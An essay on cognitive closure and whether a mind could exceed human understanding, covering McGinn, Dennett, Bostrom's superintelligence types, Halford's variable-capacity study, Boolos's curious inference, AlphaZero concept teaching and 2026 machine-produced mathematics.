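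Fodor called the condition *epistemic boundedness*. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) he argued that we should expect it of any mind whose built-in structure restricts the concepts it can form.

McGinn reasons from animals. No dog can grasp the properties of electrons. Dogs' brains and human brains are both biological organs, and such organs come in different shapes and sizes, each suited to some tasks and not to others. It would therefore be no surprise if human brains were also unable to grasp certain things. Demircioğlu, who defends the argument, compares it with Thomas Reid's reasoning that there might be life on other planets because, like the Earth, they get light from the sun and some of them have moons. Arguments like this can make a hypothesis worth taking seriously, but they can't do much more. (As far as anyone knows, the planets Reid had in mind are lifeless.)

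McGinn also claims to have found some of our blind spots. The main one is the property of the brain that explains how it produces consciousness. He thinks we could discover it only by introspecting, which makes us aware of our experiences but not of the brain behind them, or by examining a brain, where we perceive tissue but no experiences. He adds free will, the self, meaning and several other old philosophical problems to the list. He thinks they all have natural, scientific answers that human beings can't reach, so he avoids Deutsch's charge that believing in inexplicable things is like believing in gods.

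McGinn still holds this view. Closer To Truth's *McGinn’s Ultimate Mystery (Mysterianism)*, a summary he approved in June 2026, calls the bond between mind and brain "an ultimate mystery". In a more recent essay, *Cognitive Closure Generalized*, he describes closure as a biological law, though he admits that the proposed explanations for it are "not very impressive".

### Dennett and Kriegel on questions

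Daniel Dennett rejected the comparison with animals. A dog isn't puzzled by electrons, because it can't ask what they are. Humans can ask how the brain produces consciousness, so we aren't in the same position with that question as a dog is with physics. Dennett supported this in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* with the Library of Babel, an imaginary library that contains every possible book. One of its volumes must be the best account of free will that anyone could write in under 500 pages of short, grammatical English sentences. Dennett asked why we couldn't understand that book if we can understand every sentence in it.

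His argument assumes that we can understand every sentence. "A tensor is a multilinear map" is short and grammatical, but few people can understand it without some years of mathematics, and Nagel's nine-year-olds never will. Their own Library of Babel contains an excellent textbook of general relativity, which they could not understand even though it is written in the letters they use every day. A reader can also understand each sentence of a proof without seeing how the sentences fit together.

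The nine-year-olds are also a better comparison than dogs because they can ask questions. One of them might well ask why things fall. We know part of the answer, and that he will never understand it.

Uriah Kriegel made a bolder claim than Dennett. He called it a conceptual truth that if we can formulate a problem, we can also formulate its solution, because to understand a question is already to understand its possible answers. This works for questions like "Who took the bicycle?", where anyone who understands the question knows that the answer will name or describe somebody who took it. It works much less well for "why" and "how" questions. The ancient Greeks knew that rubbed amber attracts bits of straw, and they could ask why without having any idea of electric charge. Someone can therefore understand a question without yet having the concepts for its answer. The Greeks could have learned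 about charge, so the example doesn't show that anything was closed to them, but Kriegel gives us no reason to think that people can always acquire the concepts they need.

Demircioğlu gives the example of what it is like to be a bat. Many philosophers believe we can never know what a bat experiences when it finds its way by echoes, but they still think they understand the question. Dennett would deny that anything about bats is closed to us in this way, so the example won't persuade everyone.

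He also argues that some kinds of closure have nothing to do with questions. Dennett himself allowed that a chimpanzee may readily grasp something that a dog can't. If neither animal can pose questions, that inability can't explain the difference between them, so the dog must lack something else, and humans might lack something of that kind too. Demircioğlu (2017), in *Human cognitive closure and mysterianism*, replies to Kriegel at greater length. Kriegel himself wrote that we can't presume that a mind produced by evolution is "immune to all forms of principled ignorance", which concedes most of what the comparison with animals was meant to establish.

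### Having a theory without grasping it

Vlerick and Boudry think that McGinn confuses two kinds of understanding. People have *representational* understanding of something if they have an accurate and coherent theory of it, and *psychological* understanding of a theory if it makes intuitive sense to them. Either can occur without the other. Ptolemy's astronomy, in which the sun goes round the Earth, made sense to the people who studied it, but it was false. The idea in quantum mechanics that a particle can be in two places at once may never make sense to anybody, but physicists can use the Schrödinger equation to describe accurately what particles do.

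McGinn concludes that we can't have a true theory of consciousness. According to Vlerick and Boudry, his only evidence is that our heads spin when we try to imagine how grey matter could produce experience. At most this shows that the true theory would never feel right to us. To show that we couldn't have such a theory, he would have to rule out every future science of the brain, and they complain that he ignores the present one. They add that such feelings can change. Most people once found it absurd that the Earth moves, or that creatures too small to see could kill a man.

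Vlerick and Boudry's criticism of McGinn is convincing, and it removes one of the most common reasons for thinking that something is beyond us, which is that it seems so strange. But they say in a footnote that they haven't shown human minds to be open to everything. Even if we can use a theory without intuitively grasping it, somebody had to come up with it, and a mind closed to that theory couldn't have thought of it.

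Vlerick (2014), in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, argued that we should judge the reach of the "assisted mind", meaning a brain together with its notebooks, instruments and mathematics. This is fair, since nobody discovered quantum mechanics by unaided thought, but it is easy to count too much as assistance. Suppose a trained network predicts the behaviour of living cells perfectly, and nobody can say what any of its billions of numbers stand for. Its owners have an accurate device, but it would be odd to say they have a theory of cells. A physicist who uses the Schrödinger equation knows what its symbols refer to and why each step is justified, and she can apply it to an atom no one has studied. By the test of new cases she understands quite a lot, whatever her intuitions tell her. The network's owners can also get answers about new cases, but only as a clerk gets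 them from a rule book. Vlerick and Boudry describe a representation as something in an "intelligible medium", so they should probably agree that the owners lack a theory.

Closure may also be the wrong picture of how inquiry would end. *The end of inquiry* considers whether science would stop as if at a brick wall or slow down as if in a swamp. In a swamp, every further step is possible but takes more work than the last, until a lifetime is too short for the next one. That would be a practical gap, whereas a wall would be a gap in principle. Chomsky's division into problems and mysteries does not cover this second case, although such a slowdown would be enough to leave people behind if another mind could make the same progress more quickly.

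### Questions nobody can ask

Even if Kriegel were right about every question we can ask, there could be others that we can't. McGinn suggests in *Interrogative Closure* that people may be unable to ask some questions because they lack the necessary concepts. If so, we would have no sense that anything was missing, just as a dog has no sense that it is ignorant of electrons.

The physicist Wolpert (2022) takes this idea to its limit by asking what we can find out about things we can't even imagine. His example is the paramecium, a single-celled pond creature. It can't ask or answer questions about physics, and it lacks even the idea of a question. Wolpert wonders whether we lack some idea as basic as that. He makes a less extreme comparison with his dog in an essay excerpted by the Santa Fe Institute. The dog can sit and fetch, but Wolpert suspects it can't imagine that people made its food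 tin from rocks, or that machines draw the white lines it sees in the sky.

He then turns to human language, which he calls "horribly limited", and to mathematics, which depends on it. Every proof or theory that anyone has written down is a finite string of symbols from a finite alphabet. A result that Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century gives one precise sense in which such strings leave things out:

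1. We can put all finite strings in a single list, with the shortest first and those of equal length in alphabetical order.
2. So we can number everything that a given language can describe: first, second, third and so on.
3. Cantor proved that no list of this kind can include every real number (every number with a decimal expansion, including the endless ones).
4. So in any language, nearly all real numbers have no description of their own.

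It isn't obvious that this counts as a failure to understand. Mathematicians have an excellent theory of the real numbers, which includes the proof above, even though nobody could ever name most of them. Digital computers have the same limit, because their memory holds a finite string of symbols. So if thinking is computation, a superhuman machine can't name those numbers either. Wolpert's argument separates us from another mind only if that mind doesn't work with finite strings, or if it can make sense of strings that we can't.

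Arguing in human language for the limits of human language is also awkward, and Wolpert adds a caveat about self-reference. Nobody could give an example of an idea that no human can have, so humans could not confirm that such ideas exist. But the paramecium could not have confirmed that there were ideas beyond its own reach either.

### Closure and the impossibility claim

If human minds are closed to some truths, it might seem to follow at once that a mind could be beyond human understanding. It doesn't, because no other mind may be able to grasp those truths either. The impossibility claim, in its strong form, is that human beings could in principle understand anything that any possible mind could. There are two ways in which this could be true:

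- Human beings have no limits, so that we could understand every truth that can be understood at all.
- We have limits, but every possible mind has those limits too.

Deutsch defends the view that nothing in nature is beyond human understanding. Cognitive closure, as McGinn defines it, would refute this view, but it would not show that a machine could understand what we cannot. A person can therefore believe that consciousness will always be a mystery to us and also that no machine will ever understand it.

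But that combination is hard to defend given people's reasons for believing in closure. Some limits apply to every mind, or at least every mind that computes. No mind can predict a truly random event, and no machine can answer every question about which programs stop. But Chomsky, Fodor and McGinn trace our limits to the structure of the human brain, as evolution shaped it. They give no reason to expect the same limits in a brain with a different structure, let alone in every possible brain. If a dog can't understand electrons because of the way dogs are built, an animal built differently may be able to, as humans are. *Mysterianism Revisited* lists among the tenets of McGinn's view that intelligibility depends on a mind's endowment, and that nothing is unintelligible except to some mind or other.

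If there are things human minds can never understand, this makes it likely that other possible minds could understand some of them. It doesn't prove it, because the concept we would need for the mind-body problem might require a brain that the laws of physics don't allow.

A mind with different limits also needn't be superior to ours. It might easily form some concepts that we can't, yet be unable to form others that we learn at school. For a singularity in Vinge's sense, the concepts we lack would have to matter to what happens in the world. Bats may know something about echoes that no human will ever know, but this hasn't made us lose control of events. A machine's concept would matter more if it made designing new proteins easy and no biologist could learn it.

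## Differences of degree and differences of kind

People who think that no mind could be beyond human understanding usually accept that another mind might be faster than ours or remember more. Scott Aaronson and David Deutsch, for example, treat speed and memory as differences of degree that don't change what a mind can understand. But if enough extra speed, memory and connections can produce a new kind of understanding, then accepting these differences of degree means accepting that a mind beyond human understanding might be possible.

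### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described three ways in which a mind could far exceed ours.

A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind does, but much faster. The simplest example would be a whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular brain detailed enough to reproduce what that brain does. According to *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), an emulation running 10,000 times as fast as a brain could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.

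A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation. It does best at work that its members can divide among themselves. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, uses looking up a fact on the internet as an example of work that is hard to divide. A person working at ten times normal speed would find the fact in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching together would find it only a little sooner than one.

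A *quality superintelligence* can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, even if it is no faster than they are. Bostrom explains the idea by comparing humans with other animals, and ordinary people with people who lack a particular mental ability. Quality superintelligence is close to what Vinge called strong superhumanity.

Bostrom thinks the three forms differ in *direct reach*, the tasks each is good at, but have the same *indirect reach*, because each could eventually create the others. For instance, a fast mind could use its extra centuries to design a better mind, and a large enough organisation could do the same research with more people.

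Bostrom's claim can't be true of every mind. A chimpanzee thinking 10,000 times as fast would not design a human brain, and neither would a billion chimpanzees. Speed leads to quality only if a mind can already do research on minds. Human beings can, so the claim may well hold for us, but it then relies on a threshold rather like Deutsch's. Above that threshold, Deutsch expects only more speed and memory, while Bostrom expects better minds as well. If Bostrom is right, it is risky to accept that a speed superintelligence is possible but rule out a quality superintelligence, because the fast mind might build one.

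### People and other animals

The only large jump in understanding that anyone can study is the one between other animals and humans, and psychologists disagree about whether it is a difference of degree or of kind.

Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argued in *Darwin's Mistake* (2008) that human and animal minds differ in kind. Many animals can learn that things look alike, but according to Penn and colleagues, only humans can think about relations apart from how things look, and so notice that two very different pairs are related in the same way. One of their examples is a matching test, in which an animal sees a set of identical pictures and has to choose another set of identical pictures over a mixed one. Baboons and pigeons can learn to do this with sixteen pictures in a set but do much worse with only a few, whereas a person who has the idea of *same* finds two pictures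 as easy as sixteen. Penn and colleagues think the animals are responding to how varied the display looks.

Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi argue the opposite in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (2024). They think humans became able to hold and process more information in general, and that language, mathematics and our other distinctive abilities came from that. If so, other animals should have weaker versions of these abilities, and some do. Macaques, for example, have learned to produce nested sequences such as ( [ ] ), though they needed more practice than children did. Researchers had often described this kind of nesting as uniquely human.

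Some of the evidence fits either view. *Why language really is not a communication system* reports that animals in language research have learned about 300 words, as many as a three-year-old child knows. A six-year-old knows about 6,000. The paper treats this as a sign that human concepts are unique in their extent, and adds that monkeys may need thousands of trials to learn a category of pictures, while a young child can pick up a new concept at once. But a child who had the same ability as an ape and learned much faster would also be far ahead by six. We can't tell from the word counts whether the child has an ability that the ape lacks or much more of one that they share.

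Archaeology suggests that we had our capacity long before we made much use of it. *Homo sapiens* who reached central Europe more than 40,000 years ago made sequences of signs. *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs* estimates that these could carry about as much information as the earliest protocuneiform, the forerunner of Mesopotamian writing, which appeared over 30,000 years later. The estimate is an upper limit on what the signs could express, so it doesn't show that they meant anything that complex. But if it's roughly right, people became literate without needing greater capacities than Ice Age hunters had.

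Other researchers doubt that human intelligence is so special. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* traces the roots of intelligence to microbes, which sense changes around them, signal to one another and coordinate their responses. This is good evidence that thinking has a long ancestry, but weak evidence about understanding, because bacteria can coordinate without explaining anything to each other.

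The two main theories have different implications for what a mind beyond ours would require. If we differ from apes because we have more capacity, a mind with still more capacity might differ from us in the same way, and engineers already know how to add memory and processors. If we differ because we gained a new ability to think about relations, adding memory to a human mind would not make it a different kind of mind. That would take another new ability, and nobody knows whether one exists.

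Neither theory settles whether a mind beyond ours would differ from it in kind, because all the evidence comes from minds at or below our level. Even if capacity explains the whole difference between apes and humans, more capacity might bring no further change in kind. As Aaronson pointed out, computers behave this way, since giving a machine an unlimited tape expands what it can compute, but adding a second tape doesn't.

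### Four variables at a time

If a mind with a larger capacity could understand more, we should be able to find problems that exceed our own capacity. *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), a study by Graeme Halford and three colleagues, tested how many variables people can consider together.

Halford's team used statistical interactions, in which the effect of one thing depends on another. In a two-way interaction, for example, people might prefer fresh cake to frozen cake, and the preference might be stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate. If icing makes that difference between carrot and chocolate larger, the interaction is three-way. If the effect of the icing also depends on whether the cake is rich or low in fat, the interaction is four-way.

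The thirty participants were staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science, all experienced in reading such data. They looked at bar graphs of made-up results and completed a written description to match them. Each variable had two values, so every extra variable doubled the number of bars, from 4 for a two-way interaction to 32 for a five-way one. To separate the effect of extra variables from the effect of extra bars, the team compared a three-way problem with a pair of two-way problems, which together also had eight bars.

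People were significantly slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones. On five-way interactions they did no better than chance. In a University of Queensland announcement (2005), Halford quoted a participant on the four-way problems: "Everything fell apart and I had to go back".

The study measured how many things people can relate to one another, which is different from how many they can remember. You can repeat a seven-digit telephone number without thinking about how the third digit is related to the sixth. Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998), in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, had argued that psychologists should define our capacity by the complexity of the relations we can handle. Working memory seems to be small even as a store of separate items. *The Magical Mystery Four* estimates that its central part holds three to five meaningful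 items in young adults.

Halford went further in the announcement, saying that if the world were five-dimensional, we would not be able to understand it. This doesn't follow from his results. Mathematicians work in five dimensions all the time. They can't picture a five-dimensional cube, but they can prove that it has 32 corners, because each new dimension doubles the number of corners. The experiment shows how much people can hold in mind at once on one kind of problem, but people understand many things they can't hold in mind all at once.

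### Chunking and where it might fail

They do it mostly by *chunking*, which means packing several items into one unit and thinking about the unit. *How many variables can we track?* gives the example of a baker who treats "cream butter, sugar and egg together" as a single step. Chunks can contain other chunks. If someone can handle only four units at a time, but each unit stands for four smaller ones, and so on through ten levels, the whole structure has over a million parts.

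Chunking hides the parts inside each unit. If you pack distance and time together as speed, you can go on to think about speed, fuel and weight, but you aren't thinking about how distance and time make up the speed until you unpack it. This is fine as long as the parts inside one unit have little to do with the parts inside another.

Halford's graphs were difficult because participants couldn't consolidate the data. *Juggling Info* (2005) reports that his team prevented consolidation by presenting the data so that every variable changed the effects of the others. Dividing the work among several people wouldn't help either, because somebody would still have to combine the parts.

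A person with paper, however, can work out even a five-way interaction. She subtracts the 32 bars in pairs to get 16 differences, subtracts those in pairs to get 8, and continues to 4, 2 and finally 1, which is the interaction. This takes 31 subtractions, and she never has to think about more than two numbers at once. She can also say how the result would change if any one bar were taller. She may find it hard to say what the number means for cakes, but she understands it better than someone who was told the answer.

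Neither chunking nor paper can help anyone understand a system that has no pattern. Suppose a lamp is wired to twenty switches, with 1,048,576 possible settings, and its builder tossed a coin for each setting to decide whether the lamp would light. No way of grouping the switches will help you predict the lamp. A computer can store the whole table in 128 kilobytes, but it won't understand the lamp any better than you do, because there is no pattern to understand. If the lamp instead lights whenever an odd number of switches are up, all twenty switches still matter, but that one rule covers every setting.

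Chunking would be insufficient only in a case between these two, where a real pattern couldn't be broken into smaller pieces and a mind could grasp it only by holding perhaps thirty variables together. A living cell might contain patterns like this, but nobody has shown that it does. It would be hard to show, because a person who met such a pattern would probably mistake it for noise, and because even if every known way of breaking it down failed, there might be a better way.

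### A proof too long for the universe

Having the right unit can matter far more than having time. The logician George Boolos gave an extreme example in "A Curious Inference" (1987). It concerns a function f of two whole numbers, which three rules define:

- f(n, 1) = 2
- f(1, x + 1) = f(1, x) + 2
- f(n + 1, x + 1) = f(n, f(n + 1, x))

By the last rule, we find each entry in a row by looking up the entry before it in the row above. The numbers start small:

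| | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(1, x) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| f(2, x) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| f(3, x) | 2 | 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| f(4, x) | 2 | 4 | 65,536 | a stack of 65,536 twos |

A stack of twos is 2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on. A stack of four twos equals 65,536. A stack of five has 19,729 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80 digits. The number f(4, 4) is a stack of 65,536 twos, and f(5, 5) is much larger.

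Boolos added two more premises: the number 1 has a property D, and whenever something has D, so does the next thing. He concluded that f(5, 5) has D. This obviously follows, since if 1 has D then so does 2, then 3, and so on for every whole number.

It is much harder to prove this in first-order logic, the standard system that students learn. First-order logic can express statements about all the things under discussion, but not about all *sets* of those things, so it can't express the idea of everything you can reach by starting at 1 and repeatedly moving to the next thing. Roughly, a proof therefore has to go through the numbers one by one, from 1 to f(5, 5). Boolos showed that any proof in a standard first-order system needs at least f(4, 4) symbols. Ketland (2025), in *Boolos’s Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL*, quotes his remark that writing one down is "well beyond the bounds of physical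 possibility" for any conceivable creature or device.

Second-order logic, which can talk about sets, allows a short proof:

1. Call something *reachable* if it belongs to every set that contains 1 and also contains the next thing after each of its members. Then 1 is reachable, and so is the next thing after anything reachable. So 5 is reachable.
2. The first row of the table starts with 2, and each entry is two more than the one before. So f(1, x) is reachable whenever x is.
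3. Suppose this is true of row n. Row n + 1 also starts with 2, and we get each later entry by looking up a reachable number in row n. So it's true of row n + 1 too.
4. It is therefore true of every row up to the fifth and beyond, which means that f(5, 5) is reachable.
5. The things that have D form a set that contains 1 and the next thing after each of its members. Everything reachable belongs to that set, so f(5, 5) has D.

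The proof doesn't require working out f(5, 5). According to *Some more curious inferences* (Ketland, 2005), it takes less than a page when written out in full.

Most of the saving comes from the definition in step 1. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2025) got a computer to prove Boolos's conclusion automatically, but only after people had worked with the system to find one or two suitable definitions. With those, the computer could do the reasoning easily. Similarly, when Ketland divided the proof into fourteen small steps, the program verified each one quickly.

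A creature that could reason only in first-order logic could know all five premises and never reach the conclusion. Making it a trillion times faster would hardly help, because a trillionth of f(4, 4) symbols is still far too many to write. Kurt Gödel had found in 1936 that, in general, moving to a richer logical system shortens infinitely many proofs by more than any limit a computer could calculate in advance.

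The creature's gap is strictly a practical one, because the long proof exists and the creature would reach it with unlimited time. But nothing in the actual universe could give it that much time, so "given enough time and memory" means little here. A new idea would let the creature prove the result, which no possible increase in speed could do.

The same thing happens on a much smaller scale in daily life. If there are 100 people in a room and each lives in one of 99 houses, at least two must share a house. Ketland estimates that a first-order proof of this, without any mathematics about numbers or sets, would probably take more than a hundred million symbols. People who know no mathematics tell him the conclusion is obvious. Boolos thought his own example showed that standard first-order systems are a poor model of how people recognise that one thing follows from another.

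Nothing in this example is beyond human understanding, because humans have both systems, and anyone who follows the five steps above has understood Boolos's proof. The example shows only that a gain of this kind can happen. It also gives some support to Deutsch's view, since the concept that makes such an enormous difference fits into one sentence and a teacher can explain it in an afternoon. If a superior mind's best ideas were like that, we could learn them. But the creature in the example might be unable to learn about sets. Nagel and McGinn asked whether we are in that position with respect to some other concept, and logic doesn't answer that question.

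### Kelly's objection to the ladder

Describing minds as above or below ours assumes that minds can be ranked. In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, the writer Kevin Kelly rejects this assumption, arguing that intelligence has many dimensions, so it makes no sense to call one mind smarter than another. Kelly asks us to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot and a blue whale. Nobody has a scientific way to do it. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could, but it's worse than we are at many other things.

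Kelly also thinks that engineers can't make a mind that is best at everything, because a tool that does many jobs does each of them less well than a tool made for one. He points out that some machine can beat a person at any given physical task, such as running or lifting, but no single machine can beat an average person at all of them. He expects hundreds of new kinds of mind, most of them different from ours rather than superior.

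He is right that there is no single ladder, but one mind can still be ahead of another if it is ahead on most dimensions. An adult is better than a three-year-old at arithmetic, planning, reading, remembering appointments and almost everything else, though the child may pick up an accent faster. We don't need to combine these abilities into one score to see that the adult understands more.

The argument from trade-offs is stronger, but it applies mainly when resources are fixed. If two abilities compete for the same brain tissue, improving one may harm the other. A designer who can double the hardware doesn't face the same choice. A modern phone is a better calculator than most old calculators and a better camera than many old cameras. Still, Kelly's expectation of uneven minds has held up fairly well, since even the AI model that Kan and colleagues ranked first overall was bad at software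 engineering.

Kelly's essay is also hard to use as an argument against the singularity, because it lists two dozen or so possible minds that would be superior to ours in some way, including one that uses quantum computing and has a logic "not understandable to us". He would call such a mind alien rather than superhuman, but people would find what it made just as hard to understand. A mind could bring about a singularity in Vinge's sense by being far ahead in one field that mattered enough, even if it couldn't do simple things that people can.

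Kelly makes a fairer point against the hope that speed alone will bring great advances. Nobody can find out how cells age just by thinking about it. Experiments on living things take months or years, and even a mind that thought 10,000 times as fast as ours would have to wait for them. The wait would slow its discoveries, but it wouldn't help us follow its thinking once it had the results. Kelly considers superhuman AI very unlikely but not impossible, and he allows that he may be wrong.

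### The brain as a piece of hardware

Minds could have much more capacity than the human brain, whether or not the extra capacity would produce new understanding. People look very clever beside other animals, but *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence* suggests also judging them on a scale from zero to whatever is physically possible, which makes the brain's limits easier to see.

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) lists several of them. Brains are limited in the number of their cells, the energy they can use, how fast signals travel along their fibres, how often their cells can fire, how much they can remember, how reliable their parts are, and how quickly information gets in and out. Other hardware need not share these limits. *Evolution of the human brain* gives the brain about 100 billion neurons, over 100,000 kilometres of connections and an estimated storage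 capacity of 1.25 × 10¹² bytes, which is about what an ordinary laptop disk can hold. (The size of the skull and the cost of feeding a brain restrict any biological increase.)

According to *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom estimated that computer components are about ten million times as fast as neurons, and that signals can travel between them about two million times as fast as between neurons. Faster signals would allow a mind to be physically larger. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres per second, so a signal needs a little over a thousandth of a second to cross a brain 15 centimetres wide. Light travels 375 kilometres in that time, so parts of a machine could be in different cities and still exchange signals as quickly as the two sides of a human brain.

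A neuron does more in one firing than a transistor does in one switch, and billions of neurons work at the same time, so these figures don't mean that computers think ten million times as fast as people. They also don't show whether a larger machine would have new concepts.

A bigger working memory is the most direct way hardware might change what a mind can understand. How much extra processing it would need depends on what working memory does, and commenters on *Superintelligence 5* suggested several possibilities. If the brain compares every item with every other, the work grows with the square of the number of items. If it considers every possible subset, each new item doubles the work. If it tries the items in every possible order, going from five items to nine would take about 3,000 times as much work.

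Suppose a mind that handles five items gets ten million times as much computing power and uses all of it for working memory. If it compares items in pairs, it can now handle nearly 16,000 of them. If it considers every subset, it can handle 28, and if it tries every order, only 12. Nobody knows which of these is closest to how the brain works, or whether a machine would have to work the same way. But people do no better than chance with five interacting variables, so even a mind that could handle 12 might grasp at once what we can reach only by long calculation.

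## Capabilities that would mark the gap

People could recognize a mind beyond human understanding only by signs they can observe from outside, because nobody can describe an idea that no human can have. Suppose a man who can't tell red from green has two socks that look the same to him, and a friend tells him that one is red and the other green. He can put them behind his back, swap them or not, then show them to her again and ask whether he swapped them. If she is right ten times in a row, which would happen by luck about once in a thousand runs of ten, he has good evidence that she can see a difference he can't.

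But the man could also learn about wavelengths, buy an instrument that measures them, and come to understand how his socks differ. To find a gap in understanding, people therefore have to discover that someone else has an ability they lack, then try hard to understand, and fail.

### Signs that don't count

Impressive speed, stores of facts and volumes of output are poor evidence of a gap. A pocket calculator multiplies faster than anybody, and an encyclopaedia holds more facts than anyone can remember, but people understand multiplication and can read the encyclopaedia. Speed can create a practical gap if it produces explanations too long to follow, but then the evidence is the length of the explanations. If a company publishes 700 papers in a day, nobody can read them all that week, though each might be easy to understand. Hidden workings aren't evidence of a gap either, since human brains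 have them too.

Even a very large forecasting profit can come from luck. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a developer at the forecasting company Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* adds that he used AI tools. He multiplied his money by about 55,000, and someone who makes only fair bets until he either matches that or goes broke will succeed about once in 55,000 attempts. If a million people tried it, about eighteen would succeed by luck. Few people gamble like that, and the tools may well be very good, but we can't rule out luck from the profit alone.

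Three observations would be much better evidence: a useful concept that nobody can learn, a result that experts can confirm but not understand, and steady success that nobody can explain even afterwards.

### Concepts that resist teaching

If a machine uses a concept and people fail to learn it, the fault may lie with the lessons. A fair test would therefore have four parts:

1. Researchers show that the concept is useful to the machine, for example by removing it and seeing the machine's results get worse.
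2. The best available teachers, including the machine itself, spend years trying to teach it to the ablest people in the field.
3. Those people still can't apply it to new cases.
4. Another machine, with a different design and no knowledge of the concept, learns it from the same lessons.

The fourth condition distinguishes poor teaching from a limit in the students. If Nagel's permanent nine-year-olds failed a course in relativity that an ordinary adult passed, we wouldn't blame the course. Even a concept that met all four conditions would be evidence only of a practical gap.

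The nearest thing to such a test comes from chess. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned the game by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched its network for ideas that human players lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. (The journal *PNAS* published the work in 2025.)

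When AlphaZero evaluates a position, its network turns the board into a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues treated a concept as a direction in the space of these lists, meaning a particular way for many of the numbers to change together. To find candidate concepts, they took positions where AlphaZero rated one line of play clearly above another, then calculated a simple direction that separated the positions along the higher-rated line from those along the other.

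The team filtered out those of these candidates that were useless for teaching. They took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that didn't yet choose the right moves, trained it on examples of a concept, and checked whether it then found the right moves in other positions. This removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They also kept only concepts that were more typical of AlphaZero's own games than of games between people.

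Each grandmaster then worked through 36 to 48 puzzles in three rounds. In the first round they chose moves unaided, in the second they studied AlphaZero's solutions, and in the third they attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Their scores rose by 42, 25, 16 and 6 percentage points from the first round to the third, although they did not learn one of the concepts.

The study was very small. If the rounds were equal, each had 12 to 16 puzzles, so a gain of 6 points means solving one more puzzle. With four players, it's also hard to tell how much of the gain came from practice alone. But the grandmasters improved on positions they hadn't seen before, which they couldn't have done just by memorising AlphaZero's moves.

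Successful teaching is evidence against both a practical gap and a gap in principle. The grandmasters lacked certain concepts despite centuries of human chess, but they were able to learn them from a few dozen puzzles.

The result applies only to the concepts the grandmasters learned. If AlphaZero has ideas that no human could learn, the filter Schut and colleagues used may well have removed them before a grandmaster saw them. The 97.6 per cent of candidates it rejected aren't necessarily beyond us, because many were probably artefacts of the computation, and the filter tested a network's ability to learn, which may be very different from a person's. Someone looking for a gap would instead study the useful concepts that some machines can learn but people apparently can't.

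The history of Go also suggests that people can learn from stronger machines. In 2016 another DeepMind program, AlphaGo, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Its 37th move in the second game, which Schut and colleagues mention, looked like a mistake to expert commentators but turned out to be excellent. Professionals now train with such programs and play openings that their teachers would have criticised. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that people play board games better after exposure to AI that surpasses the best human players.

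A player can copy an opening without understanding it, but the copied moves soon run out, and a player who didn't know their purpose would probably waste the advantage. The best programs still beat everyone at both games, but a person can understand an idea and still lose to an opponent who has the same idea, looks further ahead and never gets tired.

### Results that people can check but not understand

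Mathematics is the best place to look for results that are certain but mysterious, because a computer can now check a proof that nobody has read. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs in complete detail. Its kernel, a small program, checks that every step follows from the ones before it. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, since a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another.

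A machine's proof would be evidence of a gap if specialists studied it for many years, with the machine's help, and still couldn't explain why the theorem was true or use the method on another problem. The machine should be able to reuse the method, because otherwise there may be nothing to understand, as with a lamp controlled by a random table. The proof of the four-colour theorem doesn't meet this standard, because mathematicians have extended its method.

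On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 major problems, and that each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63 per cent of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27 per cent.

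Many of the results are probably correct, but readers can't assume it. Leech and colleagues found that 42 per cent had a complete Lean proof. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others, which they consider normal for advanced mathematics. At that point nobody had confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems.

An earlier result shows why it matters whether a computer-checked proof matches the written paper. On 8 September, OpenAI released a solution, with a Lean proof, to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean code doesn't correspond to the paper. A mathematician who studies the paper is therefore not studying the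 argument that the computer checked. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two different proofs.

Several experts have found the new papers very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a senior mathematician who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems says that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. According to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), the number theorist Dongryul Kim told the *Financial Times* that a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, had made his own work simpler, but that he didn't know whether anyone understood it. Nobody had yet verified the proof, but if it is correct, he can use the theorem without knowing why it is true.

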